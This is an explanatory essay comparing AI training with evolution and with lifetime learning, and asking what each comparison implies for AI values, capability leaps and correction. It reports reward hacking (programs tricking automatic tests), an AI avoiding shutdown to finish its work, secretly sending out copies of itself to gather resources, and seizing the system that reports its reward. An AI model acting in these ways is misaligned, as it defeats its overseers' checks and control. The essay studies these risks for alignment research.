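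Selection may also favour traits that no breeder wants. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition between companies will subject AIs to natural selection, because AIs vary, some do better than others, and developers copy the successful ones. He expects this to make AIs selfish, as it has made most animals. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that dog breeding also meets those three conditions, yet breeders can select for docility. The more that intelligent agents direct an evolutionary process, the less it resembles blind selection. Engineers can also copy a good idea from one company's AI to another's, or redesign a system from scratch, while animals inherit mainly from their parents and change in small steps.

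Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs could be a grave danger if they "go feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing to survive. Their reply also works only as long as the people in charge select for docility. A company that keeps whichever assistant holds its customers' attention longest is also directing the process, but not towards docility.

### When a stronger process does worse

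Soares grants that human developers have foresight, which is one reason not to judge them by natural selection's record. Selection's information limits are another, because a weak optimiser's failure is very little evidence about whether a much stronger one would fail. If selection failed to make people care about fitness because it had too few bits of information, a process with more might succeed.

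Extra power helps less if the criterion itself is faulty. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure becomes a worse guide once people start using it as a target. Suppose that an AI writes computer programs and that developers keep whichever one scores best on an automatic test. One program in 1,000 tricks the test and gets full marks, while the honest ones always fall slightly short. The developers will choose a cheat whenever there is at least one among the candidates:

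| Candidates | Bits of selection | Chance of choosing a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | over 99.9% |

Developers might choose the program that scores best on a test, when a few programs can exploit a flaw in the test to look perfect. With ten candidates, they will usually get the best program that doesn't exploit the flaw, but with 10,000 they will almost certainly get one that does. A weak optimiser seldom finds a rare flaw in its criterion, so the evidence from humans may understate this danger for a strong one.

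This kind of overrating cannot happen in natural selection, because a gene's success depends only on the reproduction that actually happens. AI developers are at a disadvantage here because they have to rely on tests and ratings, even though they have far more bits of information to work with.

Developers can, however, repair a test once they notice cheating. If a repair left only one program in a million cheating, they could compare 1,000 times as many candidates at about the same risk, which is ten more bits of selection. But a more capable AI may cheat in ways that the developers cannot detect, and then they would not know to repair the test.

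## Does AI training resemble evolution or learning within one lifetime?

Comparing the power of natural selection with that of gradient descent assumes that the two processes have the same role, which may be wrong. Natural selection changes genomes, which don't contain a person's opinions or knowledge of French. Gradient descent is more like a person's education, because it changes a network's parameters, which hold nearly everything the finished AI knows. Some researchers therefore compare a training run with a human lifetime instead of with human evolution.

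The choice between evolution and lifetime learning as the analogy matters for the argument about values. Natural selection favoured reproduction but produced people who seldom pursue it for its own sake. Within one lifetime, however, a girl who grows up with affectionate dogs will probably come to want dogs to exist and to be well.

### Two ways to match humans with AI

The standard analogy compares AI training to evolution. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* sets out the argument that natural selection resembles a loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), and that because humans do not want to minimise that loss, AIs will not want to minimise theirs.

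Byrnes proposed a rival mapping in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), in which training corresponds to learning within one lifetime and evolution to whatever produced the training code. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. Pope also considers evolution a bad analogy for AI training, partly because human abilities grew rapidly for reasons specific to evolution.

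| In humans | If evolution is the training | If a lifetime is the training |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers, perhaps with an automated search over a few settings |
| Genome | The network's parameters | Training code |
| Reward circuitry | Something inside the trained network | Loss or reward |
| Brain | The trained network | The network |
| Learning in childhood | Whatever the AI learns after training | Gradient descent |
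| Adult person | The AI at work | The trained model |
| Culture | Whatever AIs go on to invent | Training data |

The comparison with learning within one lifetime can draw on more evidence. Billions of people with different upbringings are alive now, and psychologists can observe them and run experiments. Humans evolved only once, long ago, and nobody is sure which selection pressures made them so intelligent.

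But these billions of people all have much the same reward circuitry. A snake with human intelligence that grew up among people would learn the same chemistry at school as its classmates, but it would probably not come to love them, because it would lack the drives that make company rewarding to a child. An AI lacks those drives too, unless its developers find a way to supply them. The human record shows how experience shapes creatures with human drives, which came from evolution.

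People don't fully pursue the criterion that shaped them, whether AI training is compared to evolution or to learning within one lifetime. Suppose a man could press a button that stimulated his reward circuitry as strongly as possible but killed his sister. He would almost certainly refuse. Someone who thinks of training as evolution will count this as another failure, since he doesn't pursue what shaped him. But anyone designing a man would want him to refuse. An AI's values can differ from what its reward measures and also from what its developers want, and only the second difference is a failure of alignment.

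### Who designs the learner?

Byrnes's case against the standard mapping rests partly on a forecast about how engineers will build AGI. He says an AGI would have to meet three conditions to resemble the product of evolution. An automated search would have to find it. The search would have to do most of the design work, leaving the engineers unsure how the result worked. And the result would have to be intelligent without the search still running, just as a person can answer a hard question without further evolution. Byrnes expects AGI to fail at least one of these conditions.

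Byrnes thinks people will go on writing learning algorithms themselves, and gradient descent will fill in what the AI knows. His main reason is that engineers usually design things directly. The Wright brothers, for example, borrowed ideas from soaring birds but designed their aircraft themselves. Automated search is best for programs that need little computation to run and are too complicated for anyone to write, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. It suits learning algorithms poorly, because they may occupy a supercomputer for weeks and rest on a few simple principles.

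Today's language models fit this only in part. Engineers wrote the learning algorithm, but gradient descent produced the network's way of reasoning, and engineers understand little of the result. A trained model can also learn a new task from examples in a conversation without any change to its parameters, an ability that no engineer wrote. Byrnes acknowledges that GPT-3 learned in something like this way, but doubts that such learning is enough for AGI. If it is enough, the standard mapping is better than he thinks.

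In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes says that evolution affected human wishes in two steps. It produced innate drives, which then shaped each person's wishes through experience. Under his own mapping, programmers write an AI's reward themselves, so they have only one step to worry about. Byrnes thinks one step is probably better than two, but that nobody yet knows what reward to write. In 2021 he said he had no idea whether his scenario was safer than the evolutionary one.

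### The story of Ev

In Byrnes's story, a programmer, the demigod Ev, designs humans instead of evolution. Ev wants each person to have about as much genetic fitness as possible, given how everyone else behaves. She works carefully, for example by making sweet food more rewarding when a person is hungry, and adjusts the design until people in ancient Africa behave almost as if they wanted what she wants. She then leaves humans alone for 100,000 years.

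When Ev comes back in 2025, some people care intensely about things she could never have predicted, such as the position of Jupiter or the exact design of a tattoo. Others have altered the drives she gave them. They take Ozempic because they dislike their appetite, Adderall because they dislike how their attention works, and hormones to prevent pregnancy. Ev had seen drugs and contraception in ancient Africa, but on a much smaller scale.

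Ev also finds people satisfying the old drives in new ways. She gave them curiosity and a love of fine views so that they would explore the country around them, but some now explore imaginary countries in video games instead. Ice cream, social media and fentanyl affect innate drives more strongly and directly than anything in her test environment. Individuals often resist such things, but Byrnes thinks cultures tend to drift towards them as technology improves.

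So far, this has had less effect on the drives behind friendship, love and fairness, which people still satisfy mainly with other people. Byrnes worries that AI companions will change that. One provider, Character.ai, has claimed to answer 20,000 queries a second. If artificial friends could displace real ones for humans, something similar could happen to an AI with human-like social drives.

Byrnes points out that Ev could have chosen the same design for many different purposes, so whether she should be pleased with the result depends on what she wanted. If people replaced their DNA with another molecule and could no longer get cancer, Ev might be content if she cared about heredity in general, but she would be appalled if she cared about DNA itself. He concludes only that she would be surprised, and that programmers might be too, perhaps unpleasantly.

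Surprise alone is weak evidence of danger, since children often surprise their parents in welcome ways. But Ev designed every drive, tested the result and still could not predict it. Byrnes also imagines her checking on earlier creations, such as wasps and trees, which usually surprised her because the climate had changed or another species had arrived. Humans, by contrast, transformed their own surroundings, and he expects that another 100,000 years would shock her even more. The comparison is therefore most relevant to AIs that keep inventing things without supervision.

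One possible objection is that Ev should have expected ice cream after giving people a sweet tooth. Byrnes answers that this is obvious only in hindsight. The programmers of a highly inventive AI would have to predict what it would do with options they had never considered.

### What developers can do that Ev could not

Unlike evolution, developers can watch what an AI does and train it again. Pope points to this difference in *My objections to “We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023): researchers can penalise an AI when it misbehaves, but early humans could not be corrected for eating ice cream because there wasn't any. Christiano argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that developers can also keep training an AI as its intelligence gradually increases, so its values need not survive one enormous jump in intelligence. He agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get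 alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn a great deal from earlier failures.

Repeated correction is clearly an advantage of AI training over evolution, as long as the failures are visible and small enough to survive. Byrnes is less hopeful about tests before release. He has seen a great deal of human behaviour and can examine his own mind, yet he remains deeply unsure what humanity will do in future. Similarly, an AI that keeps learning will have ideas it didn't have when developers tested it.

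He takes supervision during the AI's work more seriously, since Ev failed to provide it. But supervision reduces what the AI can do alone. A company that hired an AI as chief executive would want it to pursue opportunities nobody had told it about. If a human had to understand and approve every new idea, the AI would work more slowly, and the company might fall behind its competitors.

Developers can also record every number in a neural network, change a few and run it again, which no parent can do with a child's brain. This gives developers an advantage over parents to the extent that they can interpret those numbers.

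Developers can also choose what to reward. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* (2026) contrasts this with human upbringing. Humiliating a rival or getting away with a lie can feel good, so parents sometimes have to teach kindness against the pull of a child's own reward circuitry. An AI need not have any such pull. But the freedom to choose the reward helps only if developers use it well. The same essay acknowledges that companies also train models to make conversations enjoyable, which can lead a model to agree with a user's delusions.

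### What a language model knows before it learns to behave

A baby feels hunger and pain years before it has any idea of justice. A language model develops in the opposite order. It first acquires concepts such as justice, promises and embarrassment by learning to predict text, and developers then train it to behave in particular ways.

Training on human writing differs greatly from both evolution and childhood. Neither the human genome nor a dog's contains a concept of what people would want from an ideal companion, but a language model can write a sensible description of one. One reader of Byrnes's essay on the sharp left turn compared Ev's few crude drives with the court judgments, thousands of philosophy books, and millions of personal stories, along with other people's reactions to them, that a language model learns from. Developers need only connect the model's existing concept of human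 welfare to what it does, whereas Ev would have had to build such a concept out of rewards.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* gives an example of how training can link a concept to behaviour. Models trained to help people in distress can often recognise that a belief is irrational and gently question it. This doesn't show that the link will hold in other kinds of conversation. Even a model that had memorised a whole code of conduct could still play a villain if a prompt led it to.

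Language models also learn from people differently from how people learn from each other. In an example from Byrnes, someone with no social feelings could watch a person queue for ice cream and learn that queueing leads to ice cream, without wanting to queue. Most people also pick up a sense of what is normal or admirable from watching others, but they do so selectively. A boy may take up skateboarding because someone he admires does it, and avoid it if someone he despises does. A model trained to predict text can't be selective in this way, because learning that a certain word comes next also makes it likely to write that word.

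Byrnes thinks this direct copying is why language models have mostly seemed nice. Kind behaviour in human writing is usually sincere, so a model that continues a kind passage seldom turns it into a betrayal. We can't draw this reason for hope from the human case, whether we compare AI training to evolution or to learning within one lifetime, because no human learns this way.

He expects the advantage to shrink. To show where a model's ability comes from, he offers some partly invented figures for its chance of producing a difficult proof:

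| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before training | 1 in 10<sup>50</sup> |
| After text prediction | 0.1% |
| After training on ratings | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | 30% |

Text prediction raises the chance by a factor of 10<sup>47</sup>, or about 156 bits, and all later training raises it by a factor of 300, or about 8 bits. On these figures, nearly all the ability comes from copying people. But reinforcement learning rewards whatever succeeds, including cheating that the checker misses, so more reinforcement learning could make models less like the people they learned from.

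In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) argues that imitation can't take an AI arbitrarily far beyond human knowledge. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans invented writing, science and industry over thousands of years without outside help. He thinks AIs could do the same only by searching for whatever actions achieve their goals, and that such a search is ruthless unless someone finds a way to make it otherwise.

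A commenter replied that people are goal-seekers with social feelings, so a good enough imitation of people might reproduce both their inventiveness and their scruples. Byrnes answered that models are much better at imitating what a person knows than how a person keeps learning, and that whatever process selected their new ideas would gradually dilute the influence of human text. The hopeful evidence from today's models therefore depends on how developers produce the next gains in ability. If those gains come mainly from rewarding success, the good behaviour a model learned from human text is a weaker guide to how it will behave later.

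### Bodies, childhoods and copies

Some differences suggest that AIs will not develop human vices. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces values to living things' need to keep themselves going. An animal that stops eating dies, so natural selection favoured drives such as hunger. An AI has no comparable drive. If its electricity fails, it stops, and data centre staff have to restore the supply.

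Heylighen concludes that AIs have "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values", and that they lack the competitive drive behind human wars and coups because developers and users select them for usefulness. Heylighen worries more about servile AIs that encourage disturbed people in their beliefs. Boudry and Friederich note that even intelligent aliens might share some of our selfishness and hunger for power if natural selection had produced them. They add that optimists think AI is different because natural selection did not produce it.

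Heylighen is right that nobody should expect an AI to inherit a lust for power, since it has no ancestors to inherit it from. But the pessimists' argument about shutdown doesn't depend on inheritance. An acquired preference for finishing some piece of work would be enough to give an AI a reason to avoid being shut down. Heylighen answers that there are far too many possible outcomes for any machine to calculate the value of each, and that this rules out the relentless maximiser the pessimists describe. Yet an AI would need very little calculation to see that being shut down would stop it from finishing its work.

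Heylighen also says that language models absorb human values from what people write. People write a great deal about ambition, revenge and the fear of death, so models may acquire some of the preferences he expects AIs to lack.

An AI without a body may lack some good human motives as well as bad ones. If people are kind partly because they know what it is like to be hurt, an AI that cannot be hurt lacks one of their reasons for kindness. A small child also learns how to treat people while it is weaker than the adults around it and needs their affection. An AI in training is similarly under its developers' control, but it does not need their affection.

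Copying has no close counterpart in human life, since every child has to learn its values afresh. Developers can run a thousand copies of an AI through dangerous situations, keep the version that behaves best, and go back to it if later training does harm. But copying an AI also copies its faults. If 2 parents in 100 were cruel, most children would still be safe, and the other parents could step in. If a company made a million copies of an AI that had a 2 per cent chance of a serious flaw, there would be a 2 per cent chance that every copy had it, and in that case none could be trusted to restrain the rest. An AI may also be able to copy itself, and Byrnes mentions that secretly sending out a copy to gather resources might help it do almost any task better.

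### When is a comparison evidence?

There are enough differences to choose from that an optimist can dismiss the evidence from evolution, and a pessimist the evidence from childhood. In Zack Davis's comic dialogue *The Standard Analogy* (2024), the hopeful Simplicia and the gloomy Doomimir discuss what would justify either of them in drawing a conclusion. Doomimir says that the result of training depends on the optimiser, the training data and the situation in which the result is tested.

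Doomimir gives an example from clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 is 2. Suppose a computer tries every program, from shortest to longest, until it finds one that gives correct answers for all numbers up to a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros). He expects this program to work for larger numbers too, though countless longer programs would fail on them. Evolution searched differently, by making small changes to existing animals, and humans now live with supermarkets, which didn't exist while they evolved. Neither success with arithmetic nor human indifference to fitness therefore shows whether an AI will learn to be good.

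Animal breeding shows how much the details of selection matter. Dogs are an encouraging case because people bred them to get on with humans, and many modern breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* adds that superintelligent dogs might still replace us with better owners. Doomimir prefers less encouraging examples. Breeders who selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay fewer. Experimenters who selected for small groups of insects might have hoped for insects that bred less, but they got cannibals that ate larvae.

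Simplicia accepts these examples but thinks a careful breeder could have foreseen them. A hen can beat her neighbours by laying more or by bullying them, and a breeder who compares hens in the same coop rewards both. A breeder who had asked how a hen could most easily win would have known to look for bullying. On this view, the hens are a warning about AI training mainly where developers reward an AI for outperforming others that it can sabotage.

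The two also discuss whether aliens who watched our ancestors could have predicted what modern people would be like. Simplicia thinks they could, because the aliens would have seen that people wanted sex, sugar and fun, and would not have expected them to start caring about gene frequencies. Doomimir agrees that sensible aliens could have predicted this. He adds that the same aliens could predict what today's language models will end up wanting, which will be things humans have no words for. They agree that a good enough theory of training would predict an agent's values, but disagree about whether anyone on Earth has one.

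This suggests that the human case helps forecast how a particular AI will turn out only to the extent that whatever caused the human result is also present in the AI's training. Evolution is a clear counterexample to the idea that agents automatically want whatever they were selected for, an idea Simplicia calls "really dumb". But she doubts that the cause of the human result recurs in AI training. She attributes the odd collection of human drives to sparse feedback, since natural selection rewarded reproduction without specifying how to achieve it. Developers can instead specify billions of examples of what they want. Doomimir replies that they then apply reinforcement learning, which again rewards results. Simplicia answers that they often penalise the model for drifting too far from what it would have written before, so the early examples continue to constrain it.

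We can learn how much either analogy constrains AI training only by studying current AI, not fossils or children. The analogy with learning within one lifetime has already failed at least one such test. Training a model on a narrow task sometimes changes its behaviour across many unrelated subjects, whereas people's personalities seldom change so broadly after a few recent rewards.

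## Does the human leap in ability predict a similar leap in AI?

In the past 100,000 years, or about 4,000 generations, humans have gone from stone tools to Moon landings with much the same brains. If AI abilities grew as abruptly, developers might not have time to notice that an AI's values had not kept up with its abilities, let alone fix them. Pope argues that the human leap had a cause absent from AI training, and so gives no reason to expect a similar leap in AI.

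### Learning that died with the learner

A crow learns a great deal about where to find food and whom to avoid. In Pope's account, all of this knowledge is lost when the crow dies. Its chicks inherit its genes, which its learning did not change, so they have to learn these things for themselves.

Human progress could suddenly speed up, even though brains had improved only gradually, because humans began passing on some of what they learned to the next generation. Pope assumes, conservatively, that a brain updates itself twice a second. Over a generation of 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates, while natural selection makes one. Even if people passed on only a ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. This figure is only illustrative, since much of what one brain learns, such as how to walk, every other brain learns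 too.

AI developers don't discard learning on this scale. They put most of their computation into one large training run instead of dividing it among millions of short ones. They do train each new model from scratch, but each uses far more computation than the last. If every model used ten times as much as the one before, reusing all the earlier computation perfectly would add only about 11 per cent to the newest model's total. Pope therefore sees no billionfold amount of wasted computation that an AI could suddenly start to use.

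To repeat the human leap for the same reasons, he thinks, a developer would have to do three things:

- deliberately create an inner optimiser whose own training signal doesn't mention human values;
- give it about a billion times as much optimisation power as the outer optimiser;
- let it run without supervision or intervention.

Pope compares this to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but other carmakers can learn nothing from that about their own fuel tanks.

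Language models now often reason at length before answering, which brings them somewhat closer to these conditions. But training can adjust a model based on what it wrote while reasoning, whereas natural selection had no access to an animal's thoughts. The model also begins with concepts of human values.

Pope accepts that AI could progress very fast in two other ways, by contributing to AI research or by seeking out new training data, for example by running biology experiments much faster than human scientists do. He expects either to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to study in advance. He also expects most alignment methods to keep working as AI improves. He lists eight methods and eleven recent advances in ability, and doubts that any of the 88 pairings would go badly wrong. Training on human ratings, for instance, should still work after someone finds a better balance between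 a model's size and the amount of training data. He makes an exception for methods that depend on a network's internal structure, and he considers seeking out new data riskier than contributing to research because models get their values largely from data.

### Was transmission the cause?

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit thinks Pope's historical account is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals pass on much besides genes. Many learn by copying their parents, and beavers leave dams to their young. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about a tenth of the neurons respond similarly when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another monkey do so. If animals already had such means of imitation, and passing on learning was so valuable, it is odd that no animal used this benefit before humans did.

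One reader objected that these channels carry far less information than speech does. A young monkey can copy how its mother cracks a nut, but she can't explain why the method works. This objection supports a weaker version of Pope's argument, in which animals pass on some learning but seldom improve on it from one generation to the next.

Kulveit suggests that culture began a second evolutionary search, in which ideas vary, compete and spread between brains. Such a search can start abruptly even if people's capacity to learn from each other grows slowly. Suppose 100 people can make a fish trap, and each teaches an average of 0.9 people in the next generation. After 50 generations the skill has probably died out, but if each teaches an average of 1.1 people, about 11,700 have it.

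He also thinks that AI training is very wasteful. When he wrote in 2023, a user who explained a new idea to the language model GPT-4 had to explain it again in each new conversation. Developers can train later models on such conversations, but much of what a model works out while in use may still be lost. A developer who found a way to keep all of it might see unusually fast progress, though nobody knows how fast.

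Byrnes accepts that language models transmit ideas as humans do, but argues in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that this is only one of three ingredients of human progress. People also select the better ideas and keep building on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without having received any new data.

An AI that could only produce and transmit ideas would spread plausible nonsense unless people selected the good ones. In early 2025, Byrnes thought that public models could hardly select ideas in a way that accumulates. When scientists find a mistake, they leave it out of the next textbook, but a model that notices its own mistake in a conversation doesn't change its parameters. He expected later AIs to be able to produce, transmit and select ideas, probably over a couple of years and not in a single training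 run.

People can select ideas by experiment or by judgement. Computers can check a proof or test a program, but they can't certify a business plan or a moral theory. Pope's data route implies that the need for new experiments will limit how far AIs can go beyond human knowledge. Byrnes calls that view nonsense, because some scientists learn far more than others from the same number of measurements. If he is right, we should look for whether today's AIs show good judgement in fields where nothing checks the answers.

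### AIs that work on AI

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) argues that Pope's two routes bring back the mechanism that Pope considers absent. AIs that improve AI training are like people who work out how to teach others, and AIs that gather data for their successors are like people who write textbooks. Mowshowitz also finds the three conditions too strict. He argues that an inner optimiser is no safer if it arises by accident, that it may not need a billionfold advantage, and that supervision doesn't help if it is too weak.

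Pope replied that the conditions cover only an AI leap that happens for the same reasons as the human one, and that AI could still go wrong for other reasons. He added that fast progress counts as a sharp left turn only if alignment also breaks down.

Mowshowitz puts AI at the end of a series of ever shorter eras. *Homo sapiens* has existed for hundreds of thousands of years, farming for thousands, industry for centuries and computing for decades, so AI might reach superintelligence within years. People tend to pick more of these milestones from recent times, which makes the pattern look stronger than it is. But a change that takes several years can still be sudden compared with the eras before it.

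The two also disagree about whether the human leap is evidence at all. Let *G* be the hypothesis that some general feature of optimisers causes leaps in ability. The human leap supports *G* according to the ratio

P(leap | *G*) / P(leap | not *G*).

According to Pope, Soares's argument requires the lower probability to be close to 0. Pope puts it close to 1 because he thinks culture would have caused the leap anyway. The ratio is then about 1, and the leap should hardly change anyone's view of *G*. Kulveit's doubts about the history make Pope's figure hard to justify. If the lower probability were 0.5 and the upper one 1, the ratio would be 2, which would raise a 50 per cent probability of *G* to about 67 per cent. Measurements of AI itself could easily outweigh a change of that size.

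### The pace of progress in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, so growth has risen from about threefold to about tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

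A single release can still bring a large jump. Two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, released two and a half months apart, had time horizons of about five and 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra.

The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor also doesn't always require the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks barely get harder for AIs between two and 30 minutes, so extending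 the horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models had passed that range by March 2025, so it can't explain the faster growth in their horizons since then.

AI's own work on AI seems to be part of the explanation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that its models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (recounted in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027*). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than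 three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was under 4 per cent even in their most aggressive model. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Anthropic's public models alone could suggest that capabilities jumped once, when the company introduced its Mythos models, and that the pace of progress otherwise stayed the same. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay replotted the data and found that a jump at Mythos fits well if progress afterwards is also 1.63 times as fast as before. The best description is therefore fast growth that has become faster, perhaps with one modest jump. Both the jump and the acceleration are far smaller than the 100,000-fold change in Pope's account of human history.

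The acceleration may also be narrow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found it on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's tasks with the companies' own data on research work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as Google's. METR asked models to design new tests for AIs, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models still seem weak at judging without a checker, an ability Byrnes considers essential to a human-like leap.

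A leap could still come if AI speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Progress would keep accelerating if each gain in ability led to a larger one, such as 10 per cent, then 12 per cent, then 14.4 per cent. The gains would soon fade if a 10 per cent gain led to only 5 per cent more, then 2.5 per cent. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks recent progress refutes the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent even a doubling of speed, but says that such a shortage could still slow progress later. In a debate that Patel (2026) hosted, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs better than any human expert.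 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, gave more than 50 per cent.

### Can correction keep pace?

Even without a leap, AI abilities can grow faster than developers find and repair faults. Developers do have far more opportunities to correct faults than natural selection, which has had less than three generations to respond to the contraceptive pill. AI companies often release new models every few months, so even at the present pace they can retrain a model about once for every doubling of its time horizon.

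But retraining helps only if someone has found the fault and knows how to repair it. Because no computer can check whether an AI cares about the right things, AI assistance will probably speed up work on abilities more than work on alignment. The failure to design useful tests is a bad sign, because developers need good tests to find faults. That failure was on only one task, though, and Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving at work that is hard to score.

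In 2022, Christiano hoped that continued training would keep AIs aligned. In November 2026, he warned that they might take over within six to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security are much better, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Lifland and colleagues expect AIs to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, and think companies are not on track to align them.

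Pope proposed checking whether alignment methods are keeping up by measuring whether a new advance in ability makes an existing method less effective. Mowshowitz objects that success at today's level of ability is weak evidence about much higher levels, where he expects the methods to fail. Developers would therefore have to repeat the measurement after every major advance, and act on a bad result before the next one.

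## How does a person come to hold particular values?

Developers could repair an AI's values more quickly if they knew how learning produces values. In 2022, Turner and Pope argued that the best way to find out is to study people. Humans were then the only general intelligences available to study, and every adult's values had come from a specific process in the brain, even if nobody could yet describe it.

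### People as samples

Alignment researchers had long discussed how to build an AI that wants the world to contain as many diamonds as possible. A diamond is easier to define than human welfare, because chemists can define it exactly, as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. But an AI learns its own picture of the world, so its designers don't know in advance which part of that picture will represent diamonds, or whether any part still will after the AI revises its understanding of physics. Some researchers had studied this problem using idealised mathematical agents that nobody could build.

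Turner points out that some people already want diamonds, so there must be an explanation of how they came to want them. People also keep their attachments when their understanding of the world changes. A girl who learns at school that her dog is made of cells still loves the dog. Turner imagines an alien visitor who says its species solved alignment long ago but has forgotten how, and who leaves behind a few billion working samples. Alignment researchers would surely take the samples apart before trying anything else, and he thinks they should study humans with the same urgency.

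Some readers were unconvinced. One said people want diamonds because of clever marketing, which is true but doesn't address the example of the dog. Another compared the argument to pointing out that atomic nuclei contain a lot of energy, which is no use without a way to extract it. A third said that researchers had already considered why people are kind to one another and doubted that the reasons would apply to AI. For instance, people have roughly equal power, and they treat animals, which have much less power, far worse.

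Turner and Pope answered that nobody can tell what will carry over without knowing the mechanism. No bird can lift a ton, but cargo planes fly on the same principles as birds. This is a fair reply to confident pessimists, but it applies to optimists too, because they don't know the mechanism either.

Pope was also hopeful because people differ enormously in how much they care about others. Picking the most caring person in 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of selection, and he argued that people would differ much less if human kindness were already close to its limit. But the tallest man in 1,000 is also far taller than average, and that doesn't mean men could be ten metres tall. The variation in kindness shows that something in the process of forming values makes a difference, but not how much kinder that process could make people.

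### Learning from surprise

Computer scientists have a standard formula for learning from reward:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *s* is the learner's present situation, *s*′ is the next one, and *r* is the reward that comes in between. *V* is the amount of future reward the learner predicts from a situation. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The result, δ, is the reward prediction error, or how much better things went than the learner predicted. The learner then adds some fraction of δ to *V*(*s*). (Despite the letter, *V* is only a prediction of reward, not a value that a person holds.)

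Suppose a father comes into the nursery, picks up his baby daughter and feeds her. The milk gives her a reward of 1, and being with him gives her none. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose all her predictions start at zero and she adds half of each error to her prediction.

| Visit | δ when he picks her up | *V*(his company) afterwards | δ when the milk comes | *V*(being held to feed) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
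| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.125 | 0.94 |
| After many | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

On the first visit, only the milk surprises her. On the second, he moves her into a situation she now rates at 0.5, so δ is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0, or 0.45, and she adds half of that to her rating of his company. Eventually nothing surprises her, and she rates his company almost as highly as the milk.

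Brains seem to do something similar. In the 1990s the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that were learning to expect juice. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal came first, the neurons fired at the signal instead, and they went quiet if the juice didn't come. δ behaves the same way, though a monkey's interest in a signal is very different from a daughter's love.

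The formula also predicts that her rating of her father's company will fall towards zero if he stops feeding her and his visits bring nothing else. On the next visit δ is −0.9 and her rating falls to 0.45. After four such visits it is below 0.06. Real children still love their fathers after they start feeding themselves, so something else must keep the attachment going. If his company were itself worth a reward of 0.2, for example, her rating would settle at 0.2. Much of the disagreement about human values is about where that kind of reward comes from.

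### Why a learner need not want reward

The girl fits Turner's argument in *Reward is not the optimization target*, because she never comes to want reward. The errors change how she rates her father and how eagerly she reaches for him. By the time she learns at school that she has dopamine neurons, she already cares about her father, her friends and her dog.

One critic imagined an AI that runs a company and is rewarded based on the share price. While it is weak, it can raise the price only by improving the company. Once it is powerful enough, it takes over the system that reports the price. Turner replied that the example assumes the AI wants its reward, which is the point in dispute.

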